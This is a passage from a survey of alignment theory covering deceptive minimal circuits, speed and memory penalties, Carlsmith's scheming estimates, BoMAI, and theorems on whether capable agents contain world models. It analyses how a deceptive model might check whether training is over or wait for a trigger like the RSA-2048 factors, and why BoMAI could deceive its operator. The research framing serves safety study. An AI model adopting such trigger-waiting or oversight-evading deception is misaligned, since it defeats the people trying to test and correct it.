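Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well can't be deceptive. If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well, designers could replace that part with a fixed "yes". The new circuit could never switch to predicting badly, and it would be smaller, so the original wasn't the smallest.

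This is hard to turn into a proof. The obvious approach is to find a method that turns any circuit containing such an agent into a smaller one without it. But cryptography can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no fast method can separate the agent's reasoning from the useful computation. A smaller circuit could exist even though nobody can construct it. A proof would also have to exclude some tasks, because the smallest circuit that predicts a deceitful opponent may need to contain a model of that opponent.

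Christiano's reasoning doesn't cover agents that perform well as a side effect of pursuing other aims. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people mostly want things like food and friends, which takes far less computation than working out from scratch what leads to descendants. A minimal circuit might similarly save gates by pursuing substitutes for good performance, then keep pursuing them after they stop helping. Christiano considers this more likely than deception but easier to handle, because such an agent isn't waiting for a chance to act unnoticed, so testing it in a wider range of situations can reveal the problem.

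### Hubinger's reduction

Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive if it is a learner. Take *n* tasks, such as classifying images according to a set of labeled examples that comes with each task. Let Vᵢ(π) be the expected reward of circuit π on task i, and let π* be the smallest circuit for which

(V₁(π) + V₂(π) + … + Vₙ(π)) / *n* ≥ r,

where r is the required average. The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that π* works by searching for a good policy for each task and then running it. The second is that on at least one task, the policy it finds is deceptive.

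The *n* tasks can be combined into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random and then continues exactly like that task. A circuit's expected reward on the combined task is the average above, so a circuit reaches r on the combined task if and only if it reaches r on the original set. π* is therefore also the smallest circuit for the combined task. Since π* runs a deceptive policy on one of the original tasks, the combined task is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

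The proof is valid, but it shows only that a problem which arises for a set of tasks also arises for one combined task, so the conclusion about deception depends on the two assumptions. A commenter observed that the proof uses no property of deception and would therefore work equally well for circuits that sometimes output the number 7. It doesn't use the assumption about searching either. Hubinger agrees that the proof is more general, and says the searching is meant to make it plausible that π* would be deceptive on some task.

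### Is a learner ever the cheapest solution?

People use machine learning to recognize images because they don't know how to write the program directly. If they already had the finished program, they could run it without any learning. A critic of Hubinger's argument therefore expects the smallest circuit to contain the results of learning but not the learning process. The circuit could identify the task and then apply a stored policy.

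Hubinger answers that the space needed to store policies grows with the number of tasks, while a learner stays the same size. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a learner takes 10 million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 10,000 tasks. His example is finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. There are so many such functions that repeatedly stepping downhill is probably hard to beat.

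The critic accepts that a plain table would become too large, but still expects a combination of good shortcuts to beat a general search. The bowl example shows that some kinds of search are efficient, but it doesn't settle whether the critic is right, because stepping downhill produces a number rather than a policy that could deceive anyone.

The answer also depends on whether designers limit size, running time, or both. A circuit's size includes every gate, even those that don't matter for the current input. By Shannon's estimate, a circuit for a patternless table of 30-bit inputs needs on the order of 2^30/30, or about 36 million, gates. A program with the same table in memory can look up an answer in a few dozen steps. Minimizing circuit size is therefore different from minimizing running time. If only running time counts, a table usually does better than a learner, but a size limit excludes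 large tables. An agent with limits on both length and running time is thus constrained much like a minimal circuit, and Hubinger's first assumption is most plausible for such agents.

The second assumption relies on the earlier argument about length. Hubinger expects a fast learner to favor simple policies, because simple patterns are common in real data, and he thinks simple policies may be deceptive. Someone who rejects that argument has little reason to accept that a learner inside a minimal circuit would find a deceptive policy.

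### Passing the penalty on

If both assumptions hold, the time penalty fails because it applies to the learner but not to the policy it finds. Finding a fast policy can take longer than finding a slow one. For example, the penalty would favor a policy that takes 1,000 steps to find and 100 steps per use over one that takes 2,000 steps to find and 20 steps per use.

| Policy found | Search | Each use | Total for one use | Total for 50 uses |
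|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 6,000 |
| Fast | 2,000 | 20 | 2,020 | 3,000 |

If the learner uses each policy once, a penalty on total time favors the slow policy, which takes 80 more steps than necessary. A deceptive policy could use those steps to check whether selection is over. Hubinger calls the problem of getting the learner to apply the same penalty "forwarding the guarantee" and compares it to the problem of an agent that has to trust its own successors.

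The table suggests that reusing policies is a partial remedy. If the learner uses each policy at least 13 times, the fast one takes less total time, so a penalty on total time also favors it. This makes faster policies more likely but doesn't ensure that the learner finds the fastest one, and it doesn't help when every situation needs a new policy.

A later comment on Christiano's post accepts Hubinger's argument as a reasonably convincing answer and sketches another remedy. Suppose designers have a search method that never produces deceptive models and works as well as its rivals. They use it to find a forecaster, but the forecaster then searches for a further model by some unsafe method. If the people who judge the forecasts know why the safe method is better, they will trust forecasts from safely found models more, so the forecaster would earn higher ratings by using the safe method internally.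 The comment calls it totally unclear whether a time penalty could work repeatedly in this way.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews the earlier work and adds several proposals for developing the penalty further. It cautions that results about speed priors for Turing machines or circuits may not carry over to neural networks.

### Comparing the savings with the costs

Hubinger's argument concerns whether a time penalty can rule out deception completely. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers whether a large neural network is, on balance, more likely to be deceptive or honest. A deceptive network may have a simpler aim than an honest one, because almost any long-term aim gives it a reason to perform well in training, but it has to do more reasoning.

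Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a network could save by having a simpler aim. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so leaving one out saves at most 0.0001% of the network. This overestimates the saving, because a deceptive network also has to understand what its designers want. The honest network only needs to mark one of its existing concepts as its aim. If it has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

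To estimate the extra time, Carlsmith imagines a network that takes up to 10,000 sequential steps per input. If it needs ten of them to conclude that it should perform well, it uses 0.1% of its computation on this. That share is a thousand times larger than the 0.0001% it could save on parameters, so Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra computation outweighs the savings in parameters.

The result depends on how selection trades length against time. Under S_Kt, an extra 0.1% of running time adds a penalty of log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits. An aim one bit shorter would save almost 700 times that much, so a speed prior of this kind would favor the deceptive network even on Carlsmith's figures. A rule that always picks the fastest among equally good programs would instead reject a deceptive one that took even one extra step.

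Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A network with memory could decide to deceive once and store the conclusion, or do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work. The reasoning may also need its own parameters. Both differences are so small that other details, such as when training stops, might matter more.

Checking for an opportunity can take much more computation than deciding to deceive. A program could make the check easy by waiting for a signal that testers are very unlikely to produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Recognizing the factors takes one multiplication. But Carlsmith points out that a program that waits for an unmistakable opportunity may wait too long, and meanwhile do useful work for the people trying to control it. A program that acts sooner has to tell real opportunities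 from traps. Carlsmith compares it to someone planning a crime in a police state where officers constantly stage fake opportunities.

Designers can put deceptive programs at a greater disadvantage by setting better traps, tightening time limits, or requiring the network to plan in readable text, but these measures may also make the network less useful. Hubinger and Carlsmith reached their conclusions by reasoning, and neither measured whether size or time penalties make trained models less deceptive. Hubinger favored experiments with existing penalties, but warned that such experiments could miss problems that appear only in much more capable systems.

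### Penalizing memory

A penalty can also apply to an agent's hypotheses about the world instead of to its own program. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, put a memory penalty on hypotheses in their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The design is meant to remove the agent's reasons for seeking power, so that it has nothing to gain outside its box by deceiving people.

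BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters rewards. It works in episodes and maximizes only its reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps receive zero reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only once the operator leaves, when it is too late to change the episode's reward.

But BoMAI has to learn this from experience, and two models of the world fit its experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other it is the number in the memory, which someone could alter after leaving the room. If BoMAI believes the second model, it has a reason to persuade the operator to alter the memory later.

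The memory penalty is meant to favor the first model. Each model is a Turing machine with two work tapes, an unlimited one it can use only between episodes and one of ℓ cells it can use during them. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room and updates everything else afterwards. Each extra cell multiplies a model's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, so with β = 0.01 it makes the model 100 times less likely at the start. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also penalizes the machine's internal states, since doubling their number has the same effect as adding a cell.

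They call a model benign if the reward it predicts for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

1. BoMAI plans with its most probable model, which eventually predicts the results of its actual behavior almost perfectly.
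2. If β is small enough, a perfectly accurate model starts with more than c times the combined weight of all models that need more memory. The probability that such models keep returning to first place is then less than 1/c.
3. Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, so BoMAI eventually stops using such models.

The third step is an assumption. Cohen and colleagues checked a related claim, that larger environments require more memory, using published programs for ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. In tasks whose state takes two to four numbers to describe, the network's widest layer had 8 to 24 units. In two tasks whose state takes 24 numbers, it had 400 and 1,600 units. Cohen and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. The assumption also concerns models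 that predict the world, whereas these networks chose actions.

The assumption must also cover Christiano's simulated beings, who could do much of their planning between episodes, when memory use is not penalized. A model that contained them might predict BoMAI's actual experience perfectly and make false predictions only about actions BoMAI never takes. The theorem does not show that this model needs more memory than the true one.

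A small β also slows learning. If the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, then at β = 0.01 it overtakes the crude model only after the data favor it by about 6,600 bits. The theorem doesn't specify how small β must be or how many episodes BoMAI needs, and it guarantees nothing about behavior before then. It also holds only if the true world is among the candidate models, no information leaves the sealed room during an episode, and nobody tampers with the computer.

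BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whose help it uses less and less often. But nobody could run BoMAI, because simulating the whole world alongside many alternatives takes too much computation.

Even if its model is benign, BoMAI has a reason to deceive the operator inside the room, because a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues consider this manageable. After discovering an error, the operator can use the next episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument against a new proposal, and reward it for finding the proposal's flaws.

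## What small size and good performance reveal about internal structure

The arguments about deceptive programs rest on the assumption that a capable program may have an aim and a way of planning for it. Hubinger, for example, assumes that the smallest circuit searches for policies. The agent structure problem is whether anyone can prove that a program has this kind of structure from its size and performance. Suppose a policy does well in many different environments, and its program is far too short to be a lookup table. Must the program contain a model of the world, a planner that uses the model, and some representation of what it values?

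### Behavior and structure

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) considers a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, such as an agent that keeps a warehouse stocked despite strikes, storms and thefts. The conjecture is that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process, and that the probability approaches 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes more strongly. Thomas Kwa had offered up to $5,000 for a proof or disproof.

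A search process, as johnswentworth uses the term, is a part of the system that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan for each. It need not go through all possible actions. The world model is a separate part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Apart from random noise, each part exchanges information with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface.

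The conjecture is about internal structure. A chess program that examines future positions and a table that lists the same moves behave identically, but only the program contains a search. johnswentworth therefore gives no credit for proving that a system merely behaves as if it had a model, so Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators does not qualify.

A disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof because it must cover every mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, whereas a proof is useful even if it holds in only one. Rice's theorem is not enough for a disproof because it concerns arbitrary programs, and real agents and environments are not arbitrary.

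### Filtering policies by score and length

A more formal version of the conjecture uses a filter. Run every policy for T steps in every environment of some broad class, and give each policy a single score for its overall performance. Keep the policies that score within δ of the ideal and whose programs have at most *l* bits. Let S(π) measure how agent-like the structure of policy π is, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hope is to find a function ε such that every policy that passes the filter satisfies

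S(π) ≥ 1 − ε(T, δ, *l*),

where ε shrinks to 0 as T grows and δ falls. Anyone who knew a policy's length, running time and score could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

The size limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. With binary observations and two actions, a full table takes about 2.1 billion bits for T = 30, and each step fewer roughly halves that. If *l* is 3 billion, every table for T = 30 fits, including one with the best action for every history. If *l* is a million, a table without a pattern can cover at most 18 observations. A table with a pattern can cover more, but its program must contain whatever generates the pattern.

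The limit can also be too tight. If it allows very few bits, no agent within it can do well in a broad class of environments, so nothing passes the filter. Suppose the shortest good planner takes 100,000 bits. For T = 10, a full table takes only 2,047 bits, so any limit that admits the planner also admits the table. The table becomes longer than the planner at T = 16. By T = 30, any limit between 100,000 and about 2.1 billion bits admits the planner and excludes patternless full tables.

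Longer runs help only if later steps keep counting. If each step counts less than the one before, a table that copies an ideal agent's first steps can stay close to the ideal however long the run is, as in Leike and Hutter's example. The filter is guaranteed to exclude that table only if δ is smaller than the remaining gap. The environments must also vary enough. If they are all mazes without loops, the rule "keep one hand on the wall" solves all of them without a model or a planner.

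Nobody can yet prove or refute this version, because S, the class of environments and the score are all undefined. One proposal for S is to count the bits needed to turn an ideal agent's program into the policy's program. The fewer bits this takes, the more agent-like the policy. But the count can never be much larger than the policy's own length, since one can discard the ideal agent and write the policy from scratch. A 200-bit wall-following rule is therefore within about 200 bits of every ideal agent, while a real planner that has memorized a million bits of facts may be a million bits away.

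### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Researchers have made more progress on world models than on planners or values. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent's choices reveal how its world works if the agent is reliable enough at achieving goals with many steps.

Their world has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Fixed probabilities determine the results of each action. A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest series. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the agent makes no random choices, an outsider who sees only its choices can then estimate the probability P that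 a given action has a given result, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for depth 10,001.

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent can press a red button, which succeeds if the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or a blue button, which succeeds if it opens more than k times. Blue is better for every k up to 29 and red is better from 30 on, so the point where the agent switches shows that the door opens about 30% of the time. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at 30, because betting wrongly at 29 or 30 would reduce its chance of success by more than 10%. With δ = 0.2, it could switch anywhere from 29 to 31.

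Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model, because they have to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

The theorem also implies that the policy can't have a much shorter description than the model, because the procedure that recovers the model from the policy is a short program. Suppose a world has 1,000 doors with unrelated chances of opening, and the procedure recovers each chance to within 0.03. The policy must then typically contain at least about 4,000 bits. It must contain them before it receives its first goal, because the theorem's agent has to do well without exploring first.

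Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
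| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average. These agents were designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore confirms that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone, but it doesn't show that agents designed without a model develop one.

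### What the recovered model leaves open

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the full state of the world, provided δ is below one half. But Cifuentes points out that the test goals require little planning. Because they have no deadline, an agent that has chosen a button can then act at random until it has pushed the door 100 times, and still have the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking longer.

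*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average and proves that some tasks need memory. Suppose a closed box contains a prize 90% of the time if a bell rang earlier and 10% of the time if it didn't, and the bell rings half the time. An agent that remembers the bell can win 90% of its bets on whether there is a prize. One that doesn't remember wins 50%, which is 44% below the best possible rate. Any agent that wins more than 50% on average must have kept some trace of the bell.

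Nayebi also derives "informational modularity" for tasks that fall into separate groups. The proof shows that the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter in each group. But a single memory that mixes the groups together could do this, so the result doesn't establish that the agent has separate parts of the kind johnswentworth has in mind.

All these theorems start from behavior, so they apply equally to lookup tables. A table that stores the right bet for every goal yields the same model as a planner that makes those bets. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. A size limit could exclude the tables, but none of these theorems includes one.

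### Loops in finite automata

Another theorem does concern a policy's internal structure. It models policies as finite automata, which read the goal and the history one symbol at a time and finish in a state that specifies an action. It replaces the size limit with an infinite sequence of environments, each containing the previous one and adding new goals. A lookup table here has finitely many entries and one default action for all other inputs.

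Suppose each enlargement adds 100 goals, and no policy that always takes the same action achieves more than 10 of them. A table with the right answers for 5,000 goals then achieves at most 5,000 + 10N goals after N enlargements. A policy that achieves 20 of every new 100 overtakes it after 500 enlargements. In general, a policy can't be a table if its lead over every constant policy grows without limit.

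Such a policy must take at least two different actions on infinitely many inputs each, or a finite table with a default action could reproduce it. An automaton has only finitely many states, so it can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting states. According to the proof, the automaton must therefore have at least two distinct loops, one for each action. This slightly overstates the result, because an automaton that alternates between a "left" state and a "right" state uses one loop for both actions. But at least two actions must depend on loops, whereas in a table only the default action does.

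A policy can have loops without planning, as tit-for-tat and the rule "repeat the last observation" do. A loop shows that the policy responds to some pattern that many inputs share, but the policy need not predict anything, compare options or represent a goal. The theorem also concerns only the long run, so a large enough lookup table could still do best in every environment anyone ever builds.

### Short policies without a planner

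A short program could also be a collection of rules of thumb. If the shortest planner takes 100,000 bits and each rule takes 500, any size limit that allows the planner also allows 200 rules. Those rules might not be enough for a broader class of environments, because each new kind could require another rule while the planner stays the same length. Hubinger argues similarly that a learner takes less space than many stored policies. But rules can share parts, so 10,000 of them may need far fewer than 5 million bits. Nobody has proved that such a collection must eventually become longer than a planner.

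A planner may also lack separate parts. In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, Alex Flint describes an agent that repeatedly samples possible models of the world, scores each by how well it fits the observations, and adjusts its plan slightly to do better in the models with high scores. Flint expects it to reach the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like, even though the sampling agent never stores an overall picture of the world. The example is stronger evidence against requiring separate parts than against the idea that capable agents model the world, because the agent still has to generate and score models.

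Another of Flint's examples is a system with no obvious model. A computer sends out simple robots to collect some resource, and each day it makes more robots like the ones that collected the most. The robots get better at collecting without the system predicting anything. To speed this up, the computer could learn to predict how well each design will perform and then search for a good one, which would give it a clear model and planner. Here the pressure toward agent structure comes from limited time. A limit on description length alone would favor the original process, which needs less code.

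Performance also can't reveal structure that never affects it. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. An agent may also have more structure than its tasks require, or an aim that differs from the one its designers measure but has so far led to the same actions. A size limit leaves less room for such extras, but a deceptive program may need very few additional bits.

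### If the conjecture is true

Designers might limit an agent's size in the hope of getting a tool with no goals of its own. If the conjecture is true, this would backfire whenever they also required high performance in a wide range of environments. The limit would exclude the large tables that can succeed without goals, and most of the programs that met both requirements would be planners.

To avoid goal-directed agents, designers would have to relax one of these demands. They could allow much more storage, restrict the agent to tasks that simple rules can handle, or ask only for immediate results, which don't require a model. They could also set the size limit below the length of the shortest planner, but then no agent that fits would perform well across the whole range of tasks.

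The conjecture could also help designers inspect an agent. If they knew that a short, capable program had a distinct representation of its values, they could look for that representation and check it. Richens and colleagues suggest using recovered world models to make agents safer, and their theorem guarantees more accurate models for more capable agents. But the theorem provides no way to recover an agent's values.

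If the conjecture is false, some short programs perform well without this structure, and designers might prefer one of those. They would still have to find one and tell it apart from planners that behave the same way.
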